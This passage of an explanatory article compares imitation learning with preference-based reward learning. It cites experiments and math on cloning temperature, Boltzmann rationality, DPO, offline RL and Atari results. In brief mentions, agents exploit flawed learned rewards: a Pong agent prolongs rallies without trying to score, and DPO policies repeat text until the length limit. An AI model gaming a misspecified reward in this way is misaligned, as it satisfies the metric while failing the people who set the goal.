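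At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 didn't surpass its cap.

Zhang and colleagues also analysed 100 games by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large gains in a few positions. This fits the explanation that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

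The researchers suspect that the third model failed because its data were less diverse. A player rated 1000 may play like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose, though this is weak evidence because there were only three datasets. The two successful models also levelled off at about the same rating, so a limit on what such a small model can learn from written moves could also explain the third model's failure.

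The experiment is convincing evidence that a clone can beat every player in its training data without learning from preferences. It doesn't show that a clone can find moves that no player would consider, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it does.

### When people make the same mistake

Copying the most common action fails when many demonstrators make the same mistake. If the nine operators who don't know a junction all wrongly turn left there instead of guessing, 90% of the recordings show a left turn, and the clone also turns left.

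*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tested this kind of voting by training GPT-2, an older language model, on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

A model can overcome shared misconceptions if people mostly record what they know. If the operator who knows a junction supplies most of the recordings there, the right direction becomes the most common again. In a second test, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote about those more often. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. The researchers generated all the errors, so these tests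 show that the mechanisms work but not how often real people's mistakes are independent.

Combining facts was harder when no single expert knew all of them. A larger model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

Research on *weak-to-strong generalisation* describes a related effect, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers and outperforms it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes how Burns and others trained a GPT-4-level model only on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and it recovered a substantial part of the difference in performance between them. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises several theories in which such gains occur because the strong model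 learns the consistent pattern in the labels before, or instead of, the scattered errors. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, also find that making the strong model's predictions more decisive can help, much as a low temperature does. However, the *Active-Bottleneck* paper cites large experiments in which adding more examples labelled by the weaker model eventually eliminated the gain.

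Even when most people are right, a clone may not be able to pick the most common action. Suppose half the recordings steer 30 degrees left around a pillar and half steer 30 degrees right. A clone that represents steering angles with a single bell curve centres it on zero, so it drives into the pillar, and lowering the temperature makes the collision more likely. Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022), in *ABC*, identify this weakness and change the training so that the clone aims for a common action instead of the average one.

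Low temperatures can also trap a clone in a loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), a language model made the same small errors in its choice probabilities each time it returned to the same decision, so at low temperature it kept choosing the same few paths. Similarly, at low temperature, a robot whose policy slightly favours turning back at a junction will turn back every time it gets there.

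### Noisy choices and fixed habits

Many methods for inferring rewards assume that all of a demonstrator's mistakes are slips. They use the *noisy-choice model*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and the sum runs over every available action b. β measures how reliably the person picks better actions, and 1/β is called the temperature. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best one. The Bradley–Terry model is the same formula for a choice between two attempts.

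When the only open routes are the direct one and a detour worth 3.1 less, an operator with β = 0.1 takes the direct route 58% of the time, and one with β = 1 takes it 96% of the time. Sampling a clone of either operator at temperature τ has the same effect as replacing β with β/τ, so a clone sampled at a temperature below 1 acts like a more careful version of the operator.

The noisy-choice model correctly predicts that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes one justification for this, which is that finding the best option takes effort. But the model doesn't account for habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. The model still predicts the best route on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as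 independent of the others.

This causes trouble when the reward is unknown. Suppose a learner assumes that the habitual operator has β = 1. Under the true reward, the probability of a single detour is then about 4%, and that of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 trillion, so the learner will conclude that the detour is better. If the learner assumed β = 3 instead, the probability of a single detour would be 0.01%. With β = 0.1 it would be 42%, and the detour would be weak evidence about the reward.

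In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found the same asymmetry in simulated grid worlds. Assuming too high a β made the learned reward much worse, but assuming too low a β did little harm. They propose asking people to perform tasks with a known reward and estimating β from the results. The habitual operator would take the detour in such a test too, so his estimated β would be zero and the learner would ignore his driving. Ghosal and colleagues report that estimating β improved reward learning even when people's mistakes were systematic.

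A single value of β still can't describe someone who steers well in corridors but badly at doors. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) therefore lets β vary from state to state. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies, making P(π) proportional to exp(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the policy's return. As a simplified example, suppose each operator always takes the same route, and 96% of operators take the direct one. Once an operator has taken a detour, this model predicts that the same operator will keep taking detours.

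In Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, Laidlaw and Dragan's model predicted people's actions far better than the noisy-choice model, and about as well as a behavior-cloning model trained on much more data. But they gave their model the true reward, so the test doesn't show that a learner can work out what people want from their habits.

Comparisons avoid this problem because the habitual operator can recognise the direct route as better once he sees it. His own recordings are all the same, so the learner would gain nothing from ranking them and has to try other routes to produce clips worth comparing.

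### Knowing what is good but being unable to do it

The clumsy operator can be right to take the detour. Suppose she gets through the doorway one time in four, and otherwise has to back out and take nine steps in all, for a return of −1.4. Trying the doorway then has an average return of 0.5, compared with 3.1 for the detour. The doorway is the better choice only if she can get through at least about six times in ten. The demonstrator gap exists only because the robot's own controller can steer through the doorway more accurately than she can with a joystick.

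Averaging demonstrations from more operators doesn't help if they all use the same joystick, because it will lead them to make the same errors. Their comparisons can help, since they don't need steering skill to judge how well a robot goes through a doorway. Christiano and colleagues' backflip is an extreme case of a behavior that people can judge but would struggle to demonstrate.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore argue that learners should estimate β separately for demonstrations and comparisons. A person whose β is 0.1 when driving with a joystick picks the better of the two routes 58% of the time. If her β is 1 when comparing clips, she picks it 96% of the time. In their simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people made many mistakes, even if β was the same for both, and demonstrations were more informative when people made few. Starting with demonstrations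 and refining the result with comparisons, as is common, may therefore be the wrong order for a task that is hard to control.

### A mistaken view of the goal

Comparisons don't help if the judge shares the demonstrator's mistaken belief. Suppose the misinformed operator believes that each step in the direct corridor carries an extra 2-point penalty. Without discounting, the true totals are 8 for the direct route and 6 for the detour, but he believes the direct route totals only 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, he therefore prefers the detour 88% of the time. A learner that fits his comparisons perfectly acquires his reward, and a policy that optimises it takes the detour, for a true discounted return of 3.1. His demonstrations fall as far short of optimal as the habitual operator's, but the reward error prevents any improvement.

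Collecting more comparisons from the same person only makes the learner more certain of the wrong reward, and testing the reward on those comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem.

The learner can even perform worse than the demonstrator. Suppose a contractor wrongly believes that longer answers are always better, but gets tired of writing after 300 words. Fatigue doesn't limit a language model trained on his comparisons, so the same mistake can make its answers much longer than his.

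Some mistaken beliefs are easier to correct. If the operator avoided the corridor because he thought the robot would get stuck there, a clip of it passing through safely could change his mind, since he was wrong about what would happen and not about which outcome is better. A different judge who knows that the floor is safe would also solve the problem. If a person's view of the reward changes at random with every choice, as in Huo and colleagues' model, the errors behave like slips.

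### Why worse demonstrations aren't always better

Worse demonstrations leave more room for improvement, but they may contain too little good behaviour for the learner to fit an accurate reward. The extra room does not help if the reward error grows faster than the room for improvement.

Suppose a robot carries soup around a hospital at one of four speeds. The true reward per step is 0.2 at speed 1, 0.6 at speed 2, 1.0 at speed 3, and 0 at speed 4, where the soup spills. With γ = 0.9, the best possible return is 10. Each demonstration uses a single speed.

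| | Cautious demonstrators | Skilled demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds used | Half at speed 1, half at speed 2 | 45% at speed 2, 45% at speed 3, 10% at speed 4 |
| Average return | 4 | 7.2 |
| Demonstrator gap | 6 | 2.8 |
| Learned reward at speeds 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 0 |
| Speed the learner chooses | 4 | 3 |
| Learner's true return | 0 | 10 |

This example assumes that judges compare the demonstrations within each group, and that the learner recovers the exact differences in reward between the speeds it sees and extrapolates linearly to the others. From the cautious group, it learns that each increase in speed adds 0.4 to the reward, so it chooses speed 4 and spills the soup. It does worse than the cautious demonstrators, even though their gap is more than twice as large as the skilled group's. The reward error ranges from −1.4 to 0, which allows a loss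 of up to 14 points, more than the gap of 6.

The skilled group's data is useful because it includes spills. If one cautious demonstrator had tried speed 4 and a judge had ranked that attempt last, the learner could have avoided the mistake. Average quality therefore matters less than whether the demonstrations cover the behaviours the learner will choose between. Kim and colleagues' one-portal demonstrators, who were poor but varied, are an example.

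Very bad demonstrators can also spoil a ranking that a program makes automatically. Brown and colleagues' D-REX relies on random actions making a clone worse. Suppose each state has n actions, one of which is optimal, and the clone picks it in a share c of states. If a random action replaces the clone's choice with probability ε, the probability of a suboptimal action is

(1 − ε)(1 − c) + ε(1 − 1/n).

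With four actions and c = 0.6, the error rate rises from 40% without noise to 75% when every action is random, so the automatic ranking is correct. With c = 0.1, the error rate falls from 90% to 75%, so the ranking is backwards and the learned reward favours the worst behaviour. The method therefore needs a clone that does better than chance (c > 1/n).

Even with a better clone, noise may not produce a wide enough range of bad behaviour. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, give the example of a simulated cheetah that should run forwards. Random actions leave it roughly where it started, but running backwards would be worse. Instead, they tried making bad attempts by weakening the imitator with fewer demonstrations, smaller networks, or a penalty on large weights. The demonstrations averaged 803 points, and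 the best scored 1,246.

| How they made the bad attempts | Correlation between learned and true reward | True score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 |
| Random actions | 0.941 | 2,853 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 |
| Penalty on weights | 0.996 | 8,022 |

One policy scored 8,022, so the gap was at least 7,200 points, but the policy with the least accurate reward still did worse than the average demonstration. On Ant, the four-legged robot, random actions worked best, leading to a score of 3,944. The three alternatives led to scores of about 950, below the demonstrations' average of 1,298.

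These results are preliminary and cover only two tasks. The correlations are averages over five trials, but each policy was trained on the best reward of its kind. Each task also used the same demonstrations throughout, so the experiment shows how much the range of bad attempts matters but not how the demonstrators' skill affects the outcome. T-REX's robot experiments test the effect of skill more directly.

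## Beating a cloned policy when the demonstrator is already good

Learning from preferences can outperform imitation even when the demonstrator is perfect. Suppose a robot patrols a ramp with no side rails. It earns 1 for every step on the ramp and nothing after it falls off, so with γ = 0.9 the best possible return is 10. An expert operator never lets it fall and earns 10. A clone trained on a few recordings of the expert steers over the edge on 2.4% of its steps and averages about 8. A policy trained on a reward learned from comparisons earns 9.

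That policy beats the clone but not the demonstrator, whose gap is zero. The cleaner bound still applies if we replace the demonstrator's return with the clone's, which makes the gap 2 points. If training ends 0.5 points short of the best return under the learned reward and the reward errors span 0.05, the policy loses at most 0.5 + 0.05/0.1 = 1 point, so it is sure to outperform the clone.

All the room for improvement comes from the clone's own mistakes, which greatly reduce its return because it can't undo them. If the robot could climb back onto the ramp at the next step, the same slips would reduce the return by only 2.4%. On a longer patrol, with γ = 0.99, the clone earns about 29 out of 100, while the same shortfall and reward errors lower the return of the policy trained on the learned reward by at most 5.5. Reinforcement learning helps because the policy can fall off during training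 and learn to steer away from the edge. This works only if the learned reward is low off the ramp, and comparisons between successful patrols might not make it low there.

The advantage may also disappear with more demonstrations. If ten times as many cut the clone's error rate to 0.24%, the clone would earn about 9.8 and beat the preference-trained policy.

### When a reward helps even with expert data

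*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) studies *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a learner has a fixed set of recordings, sees the reward of every recorded step, and can't practise. The learner doesn't have to infer the reward from comparisons, so the results indicate how much a very accurate learned reward could help.

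The analysis assumes that no attempt has a return above 1, as in a task that the robot either completes or fails. Let S be the number of states, N the number of recorded steps, and H = 1/(1 − γ). Let C be the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy takes an action in some state and how often the data contain that action and state. Recordings of an optimal policy have C = 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the return that each method loses relative to the best policy is at most

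cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N.

More data shrinks every term except (C − 1)H/2, which comes from copying data that don't match the best policy. The limits below are for 100 states, H = 10 and 100,000 recorded steps.

| Data | Cloning | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect match (C = 1) | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Slight mismatch (C = 1.1) | 0.51 | 0.12 |

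When the match is perfect (C = 1), cloning has the better guarantee. Kumar and colleagues also prove that in this case no offline learner can guarantee a loss much below SH/N on every task. A state missing from the recordings has neither a demonstrated action nor a recorded reward, so both methods have to guess there. Whether a reward helps with expert data therefore depends on the task or the data.

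Changing where the robot starts can leave room to improve on a cloned policy, even if every recorded action is optimal. If the expert always started from the storeroom but the robot now starts in the lobby, the recordings contain too little of the route the robot needs.

A reward can also help when a task has few *critical states*, meaning states where only a few actions are good enough. A robot crossing an open hall can head in many directions and still reach the far door, but it must steer precisely through the doorway. Cloning trains the robot to reproduce the expert's choices everywhere, while the rewards indicate that many directions across the hall will do. Kumar and colleagues prove that one offline method can do at least as well as cloning if about one step per attempt is critical. But the proof also requires the recordings to contain every action in every state a minimum number of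 times, which purely expert recordings rarely do.

Imperfect recordings may therefore be more useful than perfect ones. A noisy expert sometimes drifts towards the edge of the ramp and comes back, and the learner can learn how to recover from the rewards on those attempts. The paper claims that the loss from such data grows with √H, while the loss from cloning an expert grows with H. But the values chosen to derive this give a bound above 1, which is more than any policy can lose, so the experiments are better evidence.

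The table shows success rates on three simulated robot-arm tasks. The reinforcement learning method was conservative Q-learning, which is designed to keep its estimates of future reward low.

| Task | Clone, expert data | Untuned reinforcement learning, expert data | Tuned, expert data | Tuned, noisy-expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
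| Pick, place, open, grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

Each method had the same amount of data, and the tuning used only recorded data. The 11 tests with expert data also included mazes and human demonstrations. Across these tests, the untuned method beat the clone once and the tuned method beat it eight times, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs. In a medium-sized maze, the tuned method did only slightly better than the clone (56% against 53%), but its lead was larger when the starting points varied (67% against 55%).

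### Two ways to use the same comparisons

Developers of language models can fit a reward model to comparisons and then optimise it, or they can train the policy on the comparisons directly. The usual direct method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). For each preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, it minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), π₀ is the original policy, and β controls how closely the new policy π stays to it. This raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

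The two-stage method often works better, which is puzzling. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model is computed from the comparisons, so it can't contain information about people's judgements that the comparisons lack. Scoring new answers doesn't add any either, since nobody has judged those answers.

In simple cases, training a policy on a reward model and training it directly on preferences give identical results. Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B three times in four. A reward model that fits this scores A higher than B by ln 3. If the policy then maximises the score plus its entropy (a bonus for spreading probability over several answers), each answer's probability is proportional to exp(score), so the policy chooses A 75% of the time. Direct training without a reference policy uses the policy's log-probabilities as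 the scores. The predicted chance that a judge prefers A is then π(A)/(π(A) + π(B)), and the best fit is again 75%.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the methods are equivalent if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. The result also holds for DPO if the model can also represent the optimal policies.

Their experiments had a different result. They trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, starting both methods from the same cloned policy and using the same human comparisons. They used DPO for both so that the optimiser would be the same. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the top and bottom ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage policy's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, whether training used all the comparisons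 or only a fraction. A round of two-stage training even improved a policy that had already learned directly from the same comparisons.

Several explanations didn't fit the results. Both methods took the same number of training steps and used the same penalty for moving away from the original policy. Extra samples didn't seem to make optimisation easier, since nearly tripling the training data with summaries of new posts barely changed the win rate. The benefit also remained when all the comparisons came from one policy's summaries, so it didn't depend on the reward model learning from more varied data. Reward models did predict held-out judgements better than the scores implied by a policy's probabilities. That could account for the better summaries, but it doesn't explain why reward models learn better from the same data.

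### Why judging may be easier to learn than producing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good reward model can be simpler than a good policy. The charging robot's reward consists of two numbers, but its policy on a 20-by-20 grid must specify a direction for each of 400 squares. A few comparisons could identify the reward without settling most of the directions, which reinforcement learning can then work out from the reward.

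The two-stage method then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while direct training searches a larger set. Direct training fits scores that have to include the consequences of each choice, much like the Q-values in the noisy-choice model, so it also has to learn the planning from the comparisons.

For summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several samples as one of the same size, and a larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. The researchers also predicted that the two-stage advantage would disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways:

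- They asked for two-word summaries, which need almost no planning. Two-stage training improved the directly trained policy's win rate by about one point at most.
- They scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words match a human-written reference in the same order. A perfect judge would need to know every reference, and could then simply copy it. Two-stage training gave no improvement, although more direct training gave a slight one, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

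Both predictions came true, which is good evidence for the hypothesis on this task. But short summaries may also leave less room for improvement, and the study used one family of fairly small models. The hypothesis also implies that the gap should vanish with enough comparisons, but it didn't shrink over the range tested. The researchers attribute this to too little data.

These experiments compare two uses of preference data, and both policies start from the same clone, so the results don't show that a learner gets more from comparisons than from demonstrations. The argument about simplicity also applies to demonstrations, because a learner can fit a simple reward to them and optimise it. Ng and Russell made this argument for inverse reinforcement learning, and Swamy and colleagues cite later studies in which interactive training on demonstrations beat supervised fine-tuning.

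Relabelling demonstrations as comparisons isn't enough to beat cloning, however. SPIN treats each demonstration as better than the model's own answer, but Swamy and colleagues prove that one version of it makes, on average, the same updates as cloning. The extra term for the model's own answers averages to zero, because their probabilities always sum to 1.

### Doing better with demonstrations alone

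A clone's poor performance is a reason to collect preferences only if no better method could learn from the same demonstrations. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples where a better method exists. The examples involve questions with many correct answers, such as a maths problem that can be solved and written up in different ways. A learner needs only one correct answer to do well, but cloning requires it to predict which one the demonstrator would write.

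Cloning by maximum likelihood can fail badly even when every demonstration is correct. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers. The true reward accepts 101 of them and a wrong candidate reward accepts 100, with only one answer in common. The demonstrator always gives the common answer. If each candidate policy chooses uniformly among the answers its reward accepts, each demonstration has probability 1/100 under the wrong policy and 1/101 under the right one. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the wrong policy, which is correct 1% of the time, and more demonstrations increase that policy's likelihood advantage.

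That failure depends on forcing policies to spread their answers evenly. If policies can use any distribution over accepted answers, a different problem arises. Suppose one candidate reward accepts only answer A and another accepts A or B. If every demonstration gives A, both fit perfectly, so a policy can output B on new questions without lowering the likelihood of the data. This is a worst case, since a policy that always outputs A fits equally well and a real network might well learn to do that.

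The alternative starts by giving every candidate reward a weight of 1. For each question, the learner

1. gives the answer whose supporting rewards have the largest total weight
2. sees the demonstrator's answer, but isn't told whether its own was correct
3. discards every reward that rejects the demonstrated answer
4. doubles the weight of each remaining reward that rejects the learner's answer.

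In the 200-answer example, both rewards support the common answer, so the learner chooses it immediately. If the demonstrations are always correct, the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. The learner's answer had the most support, so step 4 adds no more weight than step 3 removes, and the total weight never rises. Each mistake doubles the true reward's weight, so after M mistakes that weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total of |R|. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. A plain majority vote among the surviving rewards can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

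A softer version of the algorithm tolerates imperfect demonstrators. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the demonstrator falls short of optimal by at most Δ, then after m demonstrations the learner's average reward is within an amount of order

√(Δ log|R|/m) + log|R|/m

of the demonstrator's. With a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, the full bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the learner is within about 0.03 of an optimal demonstrator. For a demonstrator with Δ = 0.1, the figure is about 0.20. Halving the error takes about twice as many demonstrations in the first case and up to four times as many in the second.

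Joshi and colleagues therefore offer a way to beat a cloned policy without preferences, but when the demonstrator is suboptimal, they guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator. Their method is close to Syed and Schapire's game, but its guarantee doesn't include the positive v* that lets Syed and Schapire's learner improve on a demonstrator. The method also has no practical version yet, and the paper reports no experiments. A direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate reward, and a network with n 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(32n) of them.

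Cloning still works very well if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small, known set. Joshi and colleagues show that cloning's loss relative to an optimal demonstrator then also shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

### One edit as a demonstration, a comparison and a cost

When someone corrects a chatbot's draft, the final text is a demonstration, the change implies that the final text is better than the draft, and the amount of editing measures how bad the draft was. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares imitation, preferences and learned costs on the same data.

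Their theory assumes that users are more likely to turn a worse answer into a better one than the reverse, in a ratio set by the optimal policy's probabilities for the two answers. It also assumes that a user always writes the best answer with probability at least p. Let D measure how far the original model's answers are from the optimal policy's. Under these assumptions, the theorems show that each method has a different weakness.

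- **Imitation** needs relatively few edits, in proportion to 1/ε², to come within ε of its limit, but can be left with an error of order (1 − p)D that more data won't remove. If D is 0.4, this is about 0.3 when p = 0.25 and 0.02 when p = 0.95.
- **Preferences**, through DPO, leave no such error, but the number of edits needed grows with how poorly the drafts and edits cover the answers that matter. It also rises steeply with how far the policy can move from the original model.
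- **Learned costs** also leave no such error. They work best when the cost is a simple function of the answer and the original model already gives good answers fairly often.

Imitation is therefore enough when users nearly always fix a draft completely. If they stop halfway, a learner can still use their edits to infer which changes improve a draft, then take those changes further than the users did.

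In the experiments, a language model played the user in email-writing and summarising tasks. "Strong" users corrected everything they disliked, while "weak" users corrected a random part of it. The researchers then tested each trained policy with strong users. The table shows the average amount of editing per draft, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
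|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As predicted, imitation did worse when trained on weak users' edits than on strong users' edits, especially for summaries. Preference training beat imitation on emails with both kinds of user. But on summaries with strong users, preference training was worse than no training. Policies trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers trimmed the repetition before scoring.

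The advantage of preferences over imitation on summaries with weak users is doubtful. Imitation's result there varied widely between runs, and when a different model played the test user, the two methods scored 0.77 and 0.78. Misra and colleagues didn't run the learned-cost method because it was hard to implement, so only its theorem supports the claims about it.

Combining the two objectives gave by far the best summaries but did no better than preferences alone on emails. The researchers also tried choosing among the trained policies during the 200 test rounds, based on how much editing each policy's drafts needed. This was rarely the best option, but its results were always close to the best.

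### Splitting a fixed budget

A developer with a limited budget for training examples has to decide how to split it between demonstrations and preference comparisons. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) trained over 1,000 models on up to 20,000 examples each, using supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations followed by DPO on the comparisons. The tasks were summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems.

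With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, it was generally better to make most of them comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) did as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons), so the extra 13,750 demonstrations apparently added little or nothing.

Removing demonstrations hurt performance, particularly in maths. The untrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, while good solutions required several steps in a set format. DPO penalises large departures from the original policy, and the model didn't reliably learn the format from 10,000 comparisons alone. Replacing a tenth of the comparisons with demonstrations fixed this and greatly improved the scores. Weakening the penalty helped only slightly. Demonstrations seem to help here by giving preference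 training a suitable starting point, which takes far fewer examples than making the clone as good as possible.

In these results, a demonstration is assumed to cost as much as a comparison. When Raghavendra and colleagues generated maths data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011, so the same money would have bought about twice as many comparisons. The ratio for human annotators is harder to establish because the developers of leading models usually don't disclose what they pay.

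## Experiments with games and robots

Video games and physics simulators provide an exact score, so experimenters can compare the learner with both the demonstrator and a policy trained to imitate the demonstrator. They can also train another agent on the true reward to roughly estimate the best achievable return.

### Comparisons without a demonstrator

Christiano and colleagues used no demonstrations, so they compared their agents with agents trained on the true reward rather than with a demonstrator. On eight simulated robot tasks, their agents came close with 700 human comparisons. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

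Learned rewards sometimes trained better agents than the true reward did. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices outscored the one trained on the score. In terms of the cleaner bound, the reward learned from their choices may have contained errors, but it more than made up for them by reducing the optimisation shortfall. A different learning algorithm, trained on the score alone, did about as well as the agent trained on the contractors' choices.

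The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers fitted the reward only to comparisons from the start of training, the reward captured just part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

### Human experts at nine Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on both demonstrations and preferences. They first trained a policy to imitate recordings of an expert's play, then fitted a reward model to comparisons between clips of that policy's play. They then trained the agent on the learned reward while updating the reward model with new comparisons. Most of the comparisons, up to 6,800 per game, came from a program that chose whichever clip had the higher true reward.

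With about 1,000 comparisons, agents outscored pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues also report that the combined method beat imitation in every game except Private Eye, a detective game that requires long exploration. Beating the expert was much harder. The table shows figures Brown and colleagues later compiled from these experiments for agents that received 3,400 comparisons.

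| Game | Best human demonstration | Agent with demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 19,844 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 79 | 85 |
| Enduro | 803 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 3,000 |
| Pong | 0 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 99,450 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 500 |

The agent beat the best demonstration in three games, although Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only in Pong and Enduro, where the expert was weak. The best demonstration in Pong scored 0 out of a possible 21, which left plenty of room for improvement. In Seaquest, the agent did better than imitation but scored about 0.5% of the expert's best.

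Brown and colleagues suggest that the training method limited the agents' performance. It includes a term that pushes the estimated value of the expert's actions above that of all other actions, even when another action is better. However, Ibarz and colleagues found no significant improvement when they phased the term out during training, so the term may not be the main cause.

Demonstrations helped most in games where random play rarely reaches anything worth comparing. With comparisons alone, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In the games where demonstrations helped, a fifth of them, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. In Enduro, where the expert played poorly, demonstrations made the agent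 worse.

Ibarz and colleagues also tried labelling every expert clip as better than a clip of the early policy. This helped in the three games that need the most exploration. It hurt in Breakout because the demonstrator never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind them.

Human judges generally did no better than the program, and in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge they did clearly worse. Some judges tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed in a promising direction, but the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge also penalised dying, which the game's score doesn't. In Q\*bert, the reward from human comparisons missed small differences between short clips, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it still tracked the true score well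 over 1,000 steps.

### T-REX and ranked demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues needed thousands of comparisons during training. T-REX needs a ranking of existing demonstrations and no further feedback. It works as follows.

1. Someone orders the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. A program cuts short excerpts from pairs of demonstrations. It labels the excerpt from the higher-ranked demonstration as better, even though a poor attempt can contain good moments.
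3. A neural network learns a reward that gives the preferred excerpts higher totals, using the Bradley–Terry model.
4. An agent trains on that reward by reinforcement learning.

Comparing excerpts turns a small ranking into thousands of training examples. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of excerpts from 12 demonstrations. They required the excerpt from the better demonstration to start no earlier than the other, which encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses. This assumption is sensible for many games, but the researchers added it themselves rather than deriving it from the ranking.

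The demonstrators were partly trained agents. The first T-REX column below uses a ranking of their demonstrations by true score. For the second, workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the same demonstrations, with six votes per pair.

| Game | Best demonstration | Clone | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' labels | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
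| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

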